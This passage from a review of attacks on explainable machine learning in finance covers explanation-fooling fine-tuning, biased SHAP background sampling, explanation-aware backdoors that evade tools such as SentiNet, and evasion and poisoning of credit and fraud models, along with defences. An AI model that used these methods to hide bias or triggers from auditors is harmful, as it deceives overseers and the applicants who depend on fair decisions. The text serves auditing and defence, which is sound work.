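An ordinary model was 81.2% accurate, and the manipulated ones were 77.9% to 81.1% accurate. With the method in the first row, the ordinary model's costs were 22.7 and 19.1 for the two groups. The attack therefore hid the gap between the groups partly by raising the cost of the visible route for both.

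On German Credit, where the search could change only seven features, the alteration cut men's costs by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2. Slack and colleagues think the attack is easier with more features. German Credit is the dataset closest to lending, but it gives the weakest evidence that the manipulated model looks fair, because some of the published figures conflict. For one program, the average costs are 10.5 for women and 14.0 for men, yet the reported gap is 0.06.

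The researchers tried several defences on Communities and Crime, using the method in the first row and training a new manipulated model against each. Starting the search from the average approved case hardly helped, since the alteration still cut costs by a factor of 16.9. A random starting point reduced this factor to 4.3. Adding random noise to the real record reduced it to 1.2 and also lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model to 75.3%. The attack also weakened when the search could change fewer features or the model was smaller, but a model with a quarter of the parameters was only 72% accurate, compared with 80%.

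The attack requires the lender to know which search program the auditor will use. It also assumes that the auditor examines only the model. An auditor who obtained the letters sent to men could rerun the search from the men's real records and would find that the changes advised in the letters were much smaller than those the program produced. Slack and colleagues did not test the attack on tree ensembles.

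### Advice with a margin for error

Honest counterfactuals are fragile too, because the closest one lies right at the edge of approval. As Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, point out, someone who needs to earn $500 more may get a raise of $499.95. Their program, PROBE, lets the applicant choose an acceptable probability r that the advice will fail because of such a miss. If the misses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the applicant of a logistic regression model must aim past the edge of approval by

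margin = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − r) is the number of standard deviations that a miss exceeds with probability r. Suppose a model approves anyone who earns at least £45,000, and σ is £1,000. An applicant who aims for £45,000 will fail half the time. Aiming for £46,645 reduces the risk to 5%, and £47,326 reduces it to 1%. Safer advice always costs more, and Pawelczyk and colleagues proved this for all linear models.

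PROBE was tested on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, with r set at 35%. The simulated misses were large, with a standard deviation equal to a tenth of each feature's full range.

| Model | Program | Advice that fails | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Wachter and colleagues' method | 45% | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | PROBE | 24% | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | ROAR, an earlier robust method | 0% | 1.74 |
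| Neural network | Wachter and colleagues' method | 43% | 0.26 |
| Neural network | PROBE | 25% | 0.47 |

PROBE's safer advice required applicants to make changes that were 22% larger with logistic regression and 81% larger with the neural network. ROAR's advice never failed with logistic regression, but it required changes almost three times as large as PROBE's. With the neural network, ROAR found working advice for only 6% of applicants.

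Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, distinguish setbacks in features the applicant is advised to change from setbacks in features that were supposed to stay the same. If the advice is to raise savings and the applicant saves less than planned, they can save for longer. But a setback of the second kind can make it impossible to get the loan by following the advice. For example, the bank may stop making certain loans when inflation rises, and the applicant cannot lower inflation.

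On five datasets, including a corrected version of German Credit, setbacks often raised the total effort required by ordinary advice to five or ten times that of the original plan, and on the income data to more than 100 times. Advice that allowed for setbacks initially required one to seven times as much effort as the ordinary plan, but usually much less once setbacks occurred. The credit data were a partial exception, because trying to protect the features that should stay the same did not help there. Virgolin and Fracaros chose the size of the setbacks, so these ratios do not predict what real borrowers would face.

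Both methods deal with what happens after the applicant receives the advice, while the attack by Slack and colleagues alters the record before the search begins. PROBE's search starts from the applicant's record and proceeds in small steps, so it may be open to the same attack, and neither study tested its method on a manipulated model. A safety margin could even help a dishonest lender, which could advise unwanted applicants to make large changes and call the advice prudent. PROBE removes some of the lender's discretion by letting applicants choose r.

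### Fixed rules and several answers

Hinns and colleagues doubt that auditors can reliably detect cherry-picking afterwards, and recommend limiting the lender's choices beforehand. They propose that regulators and banks agree on the programs, the ranking criterion and the features that may change, and that lenders declare their seeds in advance. Goethals and colleagues also want governments to set common standards, with independent audits. Until then, they would require lenders to disclose their explanation method and its settings.

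A public rule makes cherry-picking harder, but a lender can also use it to learn which program to train its model against. A supervisor could reduce this risk by publishing the criterion and adding its own random noise to the starting records after the lender has submitted the model. Noise was the most effective defence in the experiments, even against a model trained with noise in mind.

Lenders could also report several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a diverse set may help people more than the closest one alone. If the woman in the example saw both B and C, she could tell that C was easier. But her lender could still leave out A, and a longer list does not stop the attack on the model. In the DiCE experiments, Slack and colleagues generated four counterfactuals for each case and kept the closest, and the alteration still cut the size of the recommended change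 by a factor of 4.5. Barocas and colleagues note a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden, which a lender may cite as a reason to report fewer counterfactuals.

Lenders could avoid part of the problem by running two searches. The applicant would receive several changes they could make, and the auditor would receive the results of a search that could also vary the applicant's sex.

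## Explanations computed from selected data

A lender can also mislead without touching the model or the explanation program, by choosing the people with whom SHAP compares an applicant. For a linear model, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − mᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and mᵢ is the feature's average in the background data. Suppose a model has a feature that is 1 for women and 0 for men, with a weight of 0.5 in the risk score. If 20% of the people in the background data are women, a woman's sex gets an attribution of 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. If 80% are women, it gets only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. The model and her score are the same in both cases.

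Both figures are correct, but they compare her with different average people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats dependence on the reference data as a fault only when analysts present their result as the only possible one or do not state which data they used. A dishonest lender can meet this standard by choosing reference data that produce the answer it wants and then disclosing them in full. In the example, an auditor could catch the lender by counting the women in the data, but subtler choices are harder to detect.

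### Hiding the reason for a gap

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, describe an audit in which a company gives the auditor the model's score for everyone in its data, along with each person's group (women or men, for example). One group has lower scores on average. The company replies that the model does not rely on sex and that the gap comes from acceptable features correlated with sex. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to compare women with men and averages each feature's attributions over all the pairs. These averages add up to the gap, so the average for sex shows how much of the gap comes from sex itself. If that share is large, the company may not deploy the model.

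To protect its customers' records, the company sends the auditor only a sample of each group, which is supposed to be random, and lets the auditor query the model. The sample of women is random, but the company chose which men to include.

A small example shows why the choice of men matters. Suppose the model gives these approval scores:

| | Temporary job | Permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.6 | 0.6 |
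| Woman | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If SHAP compares a woman in a temporary job with a man in a temporary job, they differ only in sex, so SHAP attributes the whole 0.2 gap in their scores to sex. If the man has a permanent job, SHAP splits the gap equally between sex and job, attributing 0.1 to each. Both men score 0.6, so an auditor who looks only at scores cannot tell which kind of man the company selected for the comparison.

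The attack depends on such interactions between features. In a purely additive model, sex would get the same attribution whichever men the company chose. A lender that uses logistic regression therefore gains nothing from the attack if the auditor explains the model's weighted sum instead of its final probability.

The company works out how much of the gap sex would receive if each man were the only comparison. It then favours the men who make this share small, while keeping the distribution of scores close to the true one. The auditor can compare the sample only with the full list of scores, because the company has withheld everyone's other features. It runs two tests on each group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores in the company's sample with that in a random sample from the list. The Wald test compares the averages:

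z = (sample average − full average) / (σ / √M)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and M is the size of the sample. The auditor sets the thresholds so that an honest company fails at least one of the four tests no more than about 5% of the time. With 200 people, the number in the main experiments, the average score can shift by about 0.18 standard deviations before the Wald test raises an alarm. The company can also run both tests itself before it sends anything.

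Laberge and colleagues report 46 attacks on neural networks and tree ensembles. The table shows the median fall in the sensitive attribute's importance.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Gap in average score | Fall in importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.11 to 0.12 | About 90% |
| Bank marketing | Age 30 to 60, or not | 0.10 to 0.11 | About 90% |
| Adult Income | Sex | 0.19 to 0.20 | About 50% |
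| Communities and Crime | At least 90% white, or not | 0.50 to 0.54 | About 50% |

The tests consistently failed to detect the selection. The attack worked best on the two datasets with the smallest gaps, perhaps because there was less to hide, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. Chance also affected the results, since the most successful attacks on the other two datasets reached 90%. The marketing data are the closest to finance, but the model predicts which customers will take out a term deposit, not who will repay a loan.

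The attack was designed to hide one sensitive attribute at a time. A preliminary attempt to hide sex, relationship and marital status together on the income data considerably reduced the importance of two of them, but the importance of the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. The attack also applies only to the usual kind of SHAP, not to variants that fill in missing features from people who share the applicant's known values. The auditor can still see the gap, so the attack deceives them only about the reason for it.

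### Altered data behind a global explanation

A partial dependence plot is a global explanation that shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To find the height of the curve at age 30, a program sets everyone's age to 30, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's outputs:

PD(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(v, other features of person i)

US insurance regulators suggest using such plots to understand insurers' models, according to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024).

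A partial dependence curve depends on the other features of the people in the data, which an attacker can alter. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, did this with a model that predicts heart disease. By altering only the patients' resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, they could make the curve for age rise or fall as they chose. By altering three columns, they made a model that relied on sex appear to treat men and women alike. In both cases they left the model and the plotted feature unchanged, whereas an attacker who poisons the training data changes the model.

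The altered data looked similar to the original data. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the average difference per column was below 0.03. However, that average probably includes the ten unaltered columns, so the altered columns would have changed by more than the average. Complex models were generally easier to fool. An ensemble that adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors became far more vulnerable as it grew from 10 trees to 320, although random forests on the same data became more stable.

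Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor never sees the original data. Their method can keep each altered value within the feature's original range, but it does not account for correlations between features or require the altered data as a whole to resemble the original. When Laberge and colleagues used a similar method against SHAP, they soon detected it with statistical tests on the marketing and communities data. On the income data it was harder to detect, but it reduced the importance of sex by at most about 15%. Selecting real records is therefore the greater danger where an auditor can run such tests.

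### Grouping ages and races

A lender can also change how it represents people in the data. For example, if four loan applicants are aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, the youngest is ten years below the average. If the lender sorts them into two bands, under 50 and 50 or over, and replaces each age with the median of its band, the ages become 40, 40, 40 and 50. The youngest applicant is then only 2.5 years below the new average. In a linear model, this reduces the attribution to her age by three quarters.

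Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found the same effect in census records of 46,144 people in Virginia, using a tree ensemble that predicts who earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature. When they grouped ages into 12 bands of equal width, age dropped to fifth, although the model and the SHAP program were the same. In other tests, some ages moved by as many as 20 places, but the researchers had retrained the model on the grouped ages, so the explanation may have changed because the model did.

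They also searched for the age bands that would make age look least important, and tried merging racial categories. On a second census dataset, putting black and white people in one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero. Once the categories are merged, replacing a black person's race with a white person's doesn't change the record, so SHAP has no difference to measure. But the paper is inconsistent about whether the original model was kept for these tests, so they are weaker evidence that a lender could do this without retraining.

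An auditor may be able to detect the grouping, because the attributions should add up to a score that matches the model's decision. The sum didn't match the decision for about 11% of people with two age bands, about 5% with seven bands, and at most 2% with merged races. The auditor in this scenario receives data that the lender has already processed, and the paper recommends that audits cover the processing too. An auditor with the raw applications could check whether the explanation uses the same ages and categories as the model.

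### Who draws the sample

In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor already has a list of everyone's scores, so it could pick 200 men from the list at random and ask for their records. The company would disclose no more records than before, but it could no longer choose which ones. The auditor could also run each record through the model and check that the score matched the list. A dishonest company might still substitute another person's record that produces the same score, so the auditor should compare a few records with the original application files.

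Testing a sample that the company has chosen is much less reliable. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* using the disparate impact ratio, which divides the rate of favourable decisions in the group with the lower rate by the rate in the other group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a common rule requires at least 0.8. In their scenario, a supervisor with the full data runs seven statistical tests on the sample, and the company knows the tests in advance. The table shows the highest ratio the company could present while passing all seven.

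| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Newer census data on income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No gain |
| Bank account fraud (artificial data) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Doubling the sample made it harder for the company to manipulate the ratio in every case. The fraud data were the easiest to manipulate, because only about 1% of the accounts are fraudulent. A 10% sample contained 2,000 accounts, about 20 of them fraudulent, so exchanging a handful of records could change the ratio greatly. These experiments did not use SHAP, but a small SHAP background sample gives a company a similar opportunity to choose records selectively. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors limit the company's freedom to choose the sample, require large samples, combine several tests, and keep the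 right to request more data.

In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) altered the reported scores instead of the data. Their results were mixed, and on German Credit three of their six settings moved the disparate impact ratio further from 1. An auditor can avoid this attack by obtaining the scores directly from the model.

Before seeing any explanation, the auditor should also choose the background data, which is the set of people SHAP compares applicants with. The auditor should write down in advance which group these people come from (all other applicants, for example, or only approved ones), how many to use, and the seed for the random draw. Otherwise the lender can argue for a different comparison once it knows the result.

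An auditor who reruns SHAP on the lender's own background data learns little, because data selected to mislead will reproduce the misleading result every time. The auditor has to use its own background data and should expect some difference from the lender's results. A single mismatch is weak evidence of manipulation, because unmanipulated runs also disagree. In Hwang and colleagues' study of repeated SHAP runs, pairs of unmanipulated runs on the Give Me Some Credit dataset disagreed about an applicant's most important feature 43% of the time for one type of neural network.

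A better test is to draw 100 random backgrounds and see where the lender's figure falls among the results. This should work well for auditing a whole group, since an average over hundreds of people varies much less than one applicant's explanation. Laberge and colleagues found that repeated random draws rarely gave a misleadingly low figure, so a 90% reduction would stand out. The test is practical for a small sample. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 borrowers on one graphics processor. At that speed, explaining 200 people would take about half an hour, and doing so 100 times would take just over two days.

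To do all this, the auditor needs a complete list of cases with their scores and groups, the full records of the people it samples, the code that processes applications, and permission to query the model the lender actually uses. The list is the hardest to verify, because a random draw from it cannot include people the lender has left out. The auditor can compare the number of approved loans on the list with the lender's accounts, but it cannot check refused applicants this way because they have no loans. Lafargue and colleagues assume that a supervisor, such as France's banking authority, can obtain the full data, while an outside auditor sees only what the company discloses.

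Checking that the data are complete and accurate does not protect an auditor from an altered model. Xin and colleagues extended the scaffolded model to partial dependence plots and tested it on genuine French car insurance records. Computing the plot for age involves setting everyone's age to 20, for example, which creates impossible drivers, such as 20-year-olds who have held a licence for 30 years. The altered model gave these impossible drivers predictions that offset the real effect of age, so the plot became almost flat, while nearly all predictions for real drivers stayed the same.

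## Models altered so that their explanations hide the change

A scaffolded model contains a detector and a second model, and a validator who can read the code will find them. Someone who retrains a neural network can hide a bias without adding any parts, by slightly adjusting thousands of weights. The usual technique is fine-tuning, which continues training a finished network with a new goal.

### Training a network to look innocent

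Heo, Joo and Moon tried this on three image classifiers in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They trained each network further to minimise

prediction error + λ · (distance between its explanation and the one the attacker wants)

where λ sets how much the false explanation matters. Most of the attacks moved the heat map away from the right place, for example to the edge of the picture. The researchers combined three such attacks with three networks and two explanation methods, and tested the results on 10,000 new pictures. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the explanation changed enough to count as fooled on more than half the pictures, by thresholds the researchers had set themselves.

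A harder attack swapped the explanations for an elephant and a fire engine in collages that contained both. It worked on about 95% of collages for one network and on at most 4% for another. Across all the attacks, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

The new explanations would have been correct if the networks had started to use different pixels. To check this for one network, the researchers changed pixels in the order of importance given by each heat map and measured how fast the prediction weakened. The original heat map still identified the pixels that mattered to the altered network, while the new one did worse than a random order.

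Heo and colleagues also altered a network that predicted income from the Adult data. The original explanation gave race and sex high importance, and the new one gave them almost none, while the network's accuracy stayed essentially the same. They argue that a regulator could not detect such a bias without the original network or its training data, but their own pixel test needs only the altered network and would at least show that the explanation is wrong. Adding a little random noise to the weights did not expose the attack. The averaging method SmoothGrad protected better, because fooling it lowered the network's accuracy by about 10%.

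Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, applied the idea to the kind of data lenders use. They fine-tuned networks to minimise

L + α · average of |∂L/∂xⱼ| over the training cases

Here L is the prediction error and xⱼ is the sensitive attribute. The second term penalises the network whenever a tiny change in that attribute would affect the error. The researchers trained networks of ten different depths for each attribute. The table gives averages on people who were not in the training data.

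| Dataset | Attributes hidden, one at a time | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Age, sex, race | 2.7 to 3.1 | 10% to 11% |
| Bank marketing | Age, marital status | 2.2 to 2.3 | 7% to 8% |
| COMPAS | Age, race, sex | 2.7 to 3.2 | 18% to 19% |
| German Credit | Age, sex | 4.2 to 5.8 | 16% to 18% |

The attack lowered the attribute's rank under six explanation methods at once, including LIME, integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. On the income data, SHAP ranked sex among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before the attack and almost nobody afterwards. With LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29.

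A network's score can depend on sex even when its gradient with respect to sex is zero. If the data record sex as 0 or 1, the score can be flat near both values and jump somewhere between them, where there are no real people. Dimanov and colleagues' altered networks were more accurate than networks trained with the attribute held constant, which is evidence that they still used it. But LIME tests larger changes than a gradient does, so its low rankings of the attribute may mean that some networks had also come to depend on it less. Across six measures of unfairness, the altered networks treated groups more equally in some cases and less equally in others, with no consistent pattern.

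This version of the attack is also easy to notice in lending. A German Credit model that changes 16% of its decisions would fail a test requiring nearly all decisions to stay the same, although it might pass a test of accuracy alone.

### Why training leaves room for a false explanation

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why such alterations can reduce accuracy so little. Training fixes a model's scores only for cases like those in the data. If two features always move together, the data contain no case where only one changed. Training therefore doesn't determine how the score responds to changing one feature alone, which is what a gradient measures.

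Their example is a logistic regression that decides on loans from sex and income. It codes men as 1 and women as −1, scales income to between 0 and 1, and weights sex nine times as heavily as income. The bank then adds tax paid as a feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision.

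| | Sex | Income | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Altered weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Either model, after projection | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The gradient of the altered model makes sex look negligible beside the two financial features. An attacker cannot do this to a linear model by altering an applicant's record, but can do it by changing the model itself. A validator would notice such odd weights in a model with three features, but nobody could find them by reading the weights of a neural network.

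The general result is that for any model and any target explanation, another model exists that gives the same outputs on all real cases and an explanation close to the target. With the scores in the explanation scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5,

average squared difference from the target ≤ d / D

where D is the number of features and d is the number of independent directions in which real cases vary. For small pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues used 30 directions for 784 pixels, which gives a limit of about 0.04. An application form with 20 features and 12 independent directions would have a limit of 0.6, which guarantees the attacker very little. An attack may do better than the limit, but the theorem is much more alarming for pictures than for application forms. Forms are most exposed where they contain redundant entries, such as a total debt listed beside the separate debts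 that make it up.

The researchers made image classifiers produce heat maps in the shape of the number 42. Accuracy usually fell by about 0.2 percentage points and never by more than 1. A single altered network fooled three gradient-based methods.

The proposed defence, projection, removes from the explanation every direction in which real cases do not vary. In the loan example, it gives the same result for both models, with sex again by far the most important feature (last row of the table). Projected explanations were also considerably harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted them directly.

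### Backdoors that control the explanation

A backdoor acts only when its trigger is present, whereas the attacks described so far change the explanation of every case. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, built backdoors that control both the decision and its explanation. They fine-tuned an image classifier on ordinary pictures and pictures containing the trigger, a square covering 1.6% of the image. For each kind of picture, they specified the decision and explanation they wanted.

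| Attack | Decision when the square is present | Explanation when the square is present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling | Meant to stay the same | A shape the attacker chose | 82% to 89% of decisions correct |
| Red herring | The attacker's choice | A distraction | Decision changed in over 99% of cases |
| Full disguise | The attacker's choice | The same as without the square | Decision changed in over 99% of cases |

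The altered networks, like the original, were 91% to 92% accurate on pictures without the square. The full-disguise figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022).

Full disguise defeats reviewers who use explanations to look for tampering. With an ordinary backdoor, the square determines the decision, so an accurate heat map highlights the square. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this had raised hopes that explanations could uncover backdoors. A program called SentiNet automates the check by cutting out the highlighted area and pasting it onto other pictures. If the model's predictions for those pictures change too, the area probably contains a trigger. Under full disguise, the heat map for a picture of a dog highlights the dog's head, so SentiNet cuts out the head and never tests the square. In experiments by Noppel and colleagues, a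 classifier using SentiNet's measurements was correct in at least 97% of cases with ordinary backdoors and at most 66% with disguised ones, where guessing would score 50%.

The disguise works less well when the model chooses between two opposite answers. If a malware detector passes a malicious app but lists its malicious features as the reasons, an analyst will become suspicious. The researchers therefore used a red herring for malware, with ten rarely seen web addresses as the trigger. The detector classified every malicious app containing these addresses as harmless, and the ten features that the explanation ranked as most important were almost always the harmless ones the researchers had chosen.

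A credit model is like the malware detector in this respect. An approval explained by the applicant's missed payments would look wrong. SHAP contributions must also add up to the score, so they cannot all stay the same when the score changes. A bank should therefore worry more about a false approval with plausible reasons than about one that keeps the explanation for a rejection.

Baniecki and Biecek describe the reverse case, a network by Viering and colleagues that gives false explanations by default and the original ones when a trigger is present. Someone who knew the trigger could show a reviewer accurate explanations on request.

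### Six attacks on security data

In *Explainable but Vulnerable* (October 2025), Mia and Pritom ran six published attacks using data about phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. They used logistic regression, tree ensembles and neural networks. They tried to hide features such as failed logins instead of sex or race.

Makrut is the only one of the six attacks that retrains the model. It is designed to shift the model's scores without changing its yes-or-no decisions. LIME fits its simple model to those scores, so the explanation changes. On the intrusion data, the average importance of failed logins fell from 0.35 to 0.14, moving that feature from first to third. The network's F1 score also dropped from 0.82 to 0.77, so some of its decisions changed. On the other datasets, performance stayed about the same.

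Scaffolding and choosing the background data also hid features, as did one of the three versions of reordering the model's scores. The two attacks that altered individual inputs mostly failed. One barely changed the ranking of features. The other succeeded on 8% of the fraudulent-shop cases tested and on none of the others, although its inventors had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on malware. Mia and Pritom had to rebuild that attack without the original code, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that for tabular data, someone who controls the model or the background data is more dangerous than someone who can edit one record.

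Mia and Pritom found reliable published defences against only two of the six attacks, scaffolding and selected background data. For Makrut they suggest federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model so that none controls it alone. But Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag warn in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) that one participant can corrupt such a model through its own contribution.

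### Checking a model bought from a vendor

A bank that buys a credit model as a file can compute a digital fingerprint of the file it approved and regularly check that the model in use has the same one. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so this check, together with limits on who can replace the file, protects against tampering by the bank's own staff and intruders. It does not protect against tampering by the vendor before delivery, because the bank would then have taken the fingerprint from the altered model.

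When the vendor sends an update, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same applicants and count the decisions that differ. This would catch retraining as crude as in the German Credit experiment, but it would miss a backdoor unless some of the applications contained the trigger. Honest updates also change decisions, so the bank would have to ask the vendor to explain the changes.

Comparing weights is less informative. Noppel and colleagues found that their backdoors changed the weights more than ordinary backdoors do. But Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked image networks with clean originals and saw only slight changes in those that used batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. They warn that even a negligible change in the rescaling can be enough for an attack.

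Their remedy is to discard the learned rescaling when the network is in use and recalculate it from each batch of images. This cut the backdoors' success rate by about 99% without a clean original or retraining. It would suit lenders poorly, though, because tree ensembles have no rescaling layers, and in a network that scores applications, one applicant's result would depend on who else was in the batch.

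Projection requires the model's gradients, so it too works only for smooth models whose internals the bank can see. The bank would estimate the realistic directions from its own customers' data. Anders and colleagues needed 48 hours on four graphics processors to estimate them for one set of photographs, but for simpler pictures they used a method based on similar cases, which needs less computation. In a loan book, that method could hide discrimination just as Neighbourhood SHAP can, because if the customers most similar to a woman are all women, sex drops out of her explanation.

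A bank can test a model's behaviour directly, without relying on explanations. In the loan example, switching an applicant's sex changes the weighted sum by 1.8 in both the original and the altered model, while moving from the lowest income to the highest, and adjusting tax to match, changes it by at most 0.1. Switching sex would also reveal a network whose score is flat near each recorded value of sex but jumps between them. The bank should also compare approval rates for men and women, in case other features act as proxies for sex.

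Banks may not know which groups to compare. *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence* (2022) proposes a way to search models trained by third parties for unfairly treated groups. The method starts from the assumption that the model is fair, then looks for the group whose treatment most strongly contradicts that assumption and the attributes that define it. A search over many small groups will find some large gaps by chance, so the bank should confirm any finding on new applications.

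Behaviour tests can miss a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a combination of five entries, each of which occurs independently in one application in ten. The full combination then occurs once in 100,000 applications, and a test on 10,000 past applicants has only about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the bank reviewed the false approval, a red-herring backdoor would produce a plausible explanation for it.

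If the vendor offers the model only as an online service, the bank cannot fingerprint the model, inspect its weights or compute gradients. It can still periodically resubmit a fixed set of old applications and check that the scores have not changed without notice. The vendor could recognise repeated applications and answer them from the old model, so the bank should also keep the scores from live decisions and resubmit a few of those applications, choosing different ones each time.

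## Attacks on credit, fraud and trading models

A backdoor requires access to a model before it goes into use, but most attacks on the decisions of financial models need less access. In evasion, an attacker alters an application or transaction so that a finished model gives the wrong answer. Data poisoning involves altering the data the model learns from.

### Why financial records are harder to alter than pictures

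An attacker can change any pixel of an image and still have an image. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy explain in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that tabular data is different because some features are categories, some cannot change, and many depend on each other.

An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and repays €1,200 on existing loans has a debt ratio of 0.40. An attack designed for images might change only the ratio, lowering it to 0.25. That would contradict the stated income and repayments, so the applicant would also have to claim an income of €4,800 or repayments of €750, and the bank can check both.

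The figures in company accounts are even more tightly linked. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated companies tried to inflate their earnings per share while lowering a score that warns of accounting fraud. Every alteration had to keep the balance sheet consistent within each year and from one year to the next. Given full access to the model, the attack achieved both aims about half the time.

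Fraud detectors pose a different difficulty for attackers. A customer submits only a few facts about a transfer, such as the amount, time and recipient, and the bank combines them with past transfers to calculate features such as the total sent in 30 days. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attack designed for pictures would alter these totals directly. It might produce a seven-day total larger than the 30-day total, which no series of transfers could produce.

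Changes also take money and effort. The attack in *CaFA* (2025) accounts for this. It learns from the data which combinations of values never occur, then looks for a low-cost change that avoids them. On three datasets, it found more valid changes than earlier methods, at lower cost. Many studies are less realistic. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which covers online peer-to-peer lending, acknowledges that its simulated attacks do not fully reflect what borrowers can change, what they stand to gain or what lenders verify.

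### Attacks at each stage of a model's life

Zeng and colleagues sort their 17 types of attack by the stage at which the attacker intervenes.

| Stage | Types | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | 6 | Corrupts the training data, or the updates that several banks contribute to a shared model |
| Everyday use | 4 | Alters inputs, sometimes after practising on an imitation of the model |
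| Operation and monitoring | 7 | Hides instructions in text that a language model reads, or fakes a face for an identity check |

In one of the training attacks, Kure and colleagues randomly swapped labels between fraudulent and honest insurance claims. Changing 5% of the labels reduced the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%. The effect may have been so large because fraud is usually rare. If 6% of claims were fraudulent, swapping 5% of all labels would mark 2.5 of every 6 frauds as honest. But the attacker needs permission to edit labels, which an employee or data supplier might have but an ordinary fraudster would not.

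Foka and colleagues needed no such access to attack a logistic regression that detects card fraud. They altered fraudulent payments, and the share the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. The same alterations were 94% as effective against a random forest, so a bank gains little by keeping its type of model secret. However, the public dataset they used replaces most features with mathematical mixtures of the originals to protect customers, so nobody can tell whether the altered records correspond to payments a person could make.

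Trading programs often forecast prices from the order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell. In another experiment that Zeng and colleagues summarise, the attacker could add orders within a budget, but only in whole shares, and could not change prices directly. The attack made all the forecasting models less reliable. A linear model withstood it better than a simple neural network did, although the network forecast more accurately under normal conditions. Expensive, thinly traded shares were harder to attack because whole-share orders were too coarse for the precise changes the attack required.

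### A bank's overdraft system

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tests a model that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, built. The bank uses it to decide whether to allow a payment that would overdraw a customer's account. The model is a random forest of 500 trees that uses 46 features. Staff review the requests it refuses, but approvals are automatic, so nobody would examine a wrongful approval at the time.

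The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the features and the rules that link them, and can see the model's score for any trial request, but cannot see inside the model. The attacker can change 16 features, while the other 30 are outside the customer's control. For a refused request x₀, the attacker looks for an altered request x that will

minimise d(x, x₀)

subject to f(x) = approval, x obeys every rule, and xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for each feature i that cannot change

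Three existing attacks, which ignored the rules, changed the model's decision for 17% to 80% of the requests, but none of the altered requests were valid.

The researchers then wrote a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate requests and preferentially keeps those that obey the rules, win approval, stay close to the original request and ask for a large overdraft. They ran it on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused.

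| What the search found | Share of the 4,000 requests |
|---|---|
| A version that obeyed the rules | 58.9% |
| A version that won approval | 27.1% |
| A version that did both | 17.2% |
| A version that did both, for an overdraft above 1,000 | 8.45% |

The search therefore succeeded for about one request in 12. Even this rate probably overstates the danger from ordinary customers. The search tries thousands of candidates for each request, and a bank would notice someone who asked for thousands of overdrafts, so an attacker would need a copy of the model or help from inside the bank. The rules also ensure only that the numbers agree with each other, and a customer may be unable to make them true. However, a criminal who controlled many accounts could start from the most promising ones.

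Ghamizi and colleagues then retrained the model on 4,000 of the successful requests, labelled as refusals. The same search, run on 4,000 new requests, found no successful attacks, which puts its success rate below about 0.1%. They did not try a different attack on the retrained model, or report how many more honest customers it would refuse. They suggest running the old and new models side by side and treating a request that only the old one approves as a likely attack. This would also flag some honest requests, because the two models will disagree about some of those too.

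### Frauds that retrain the detector

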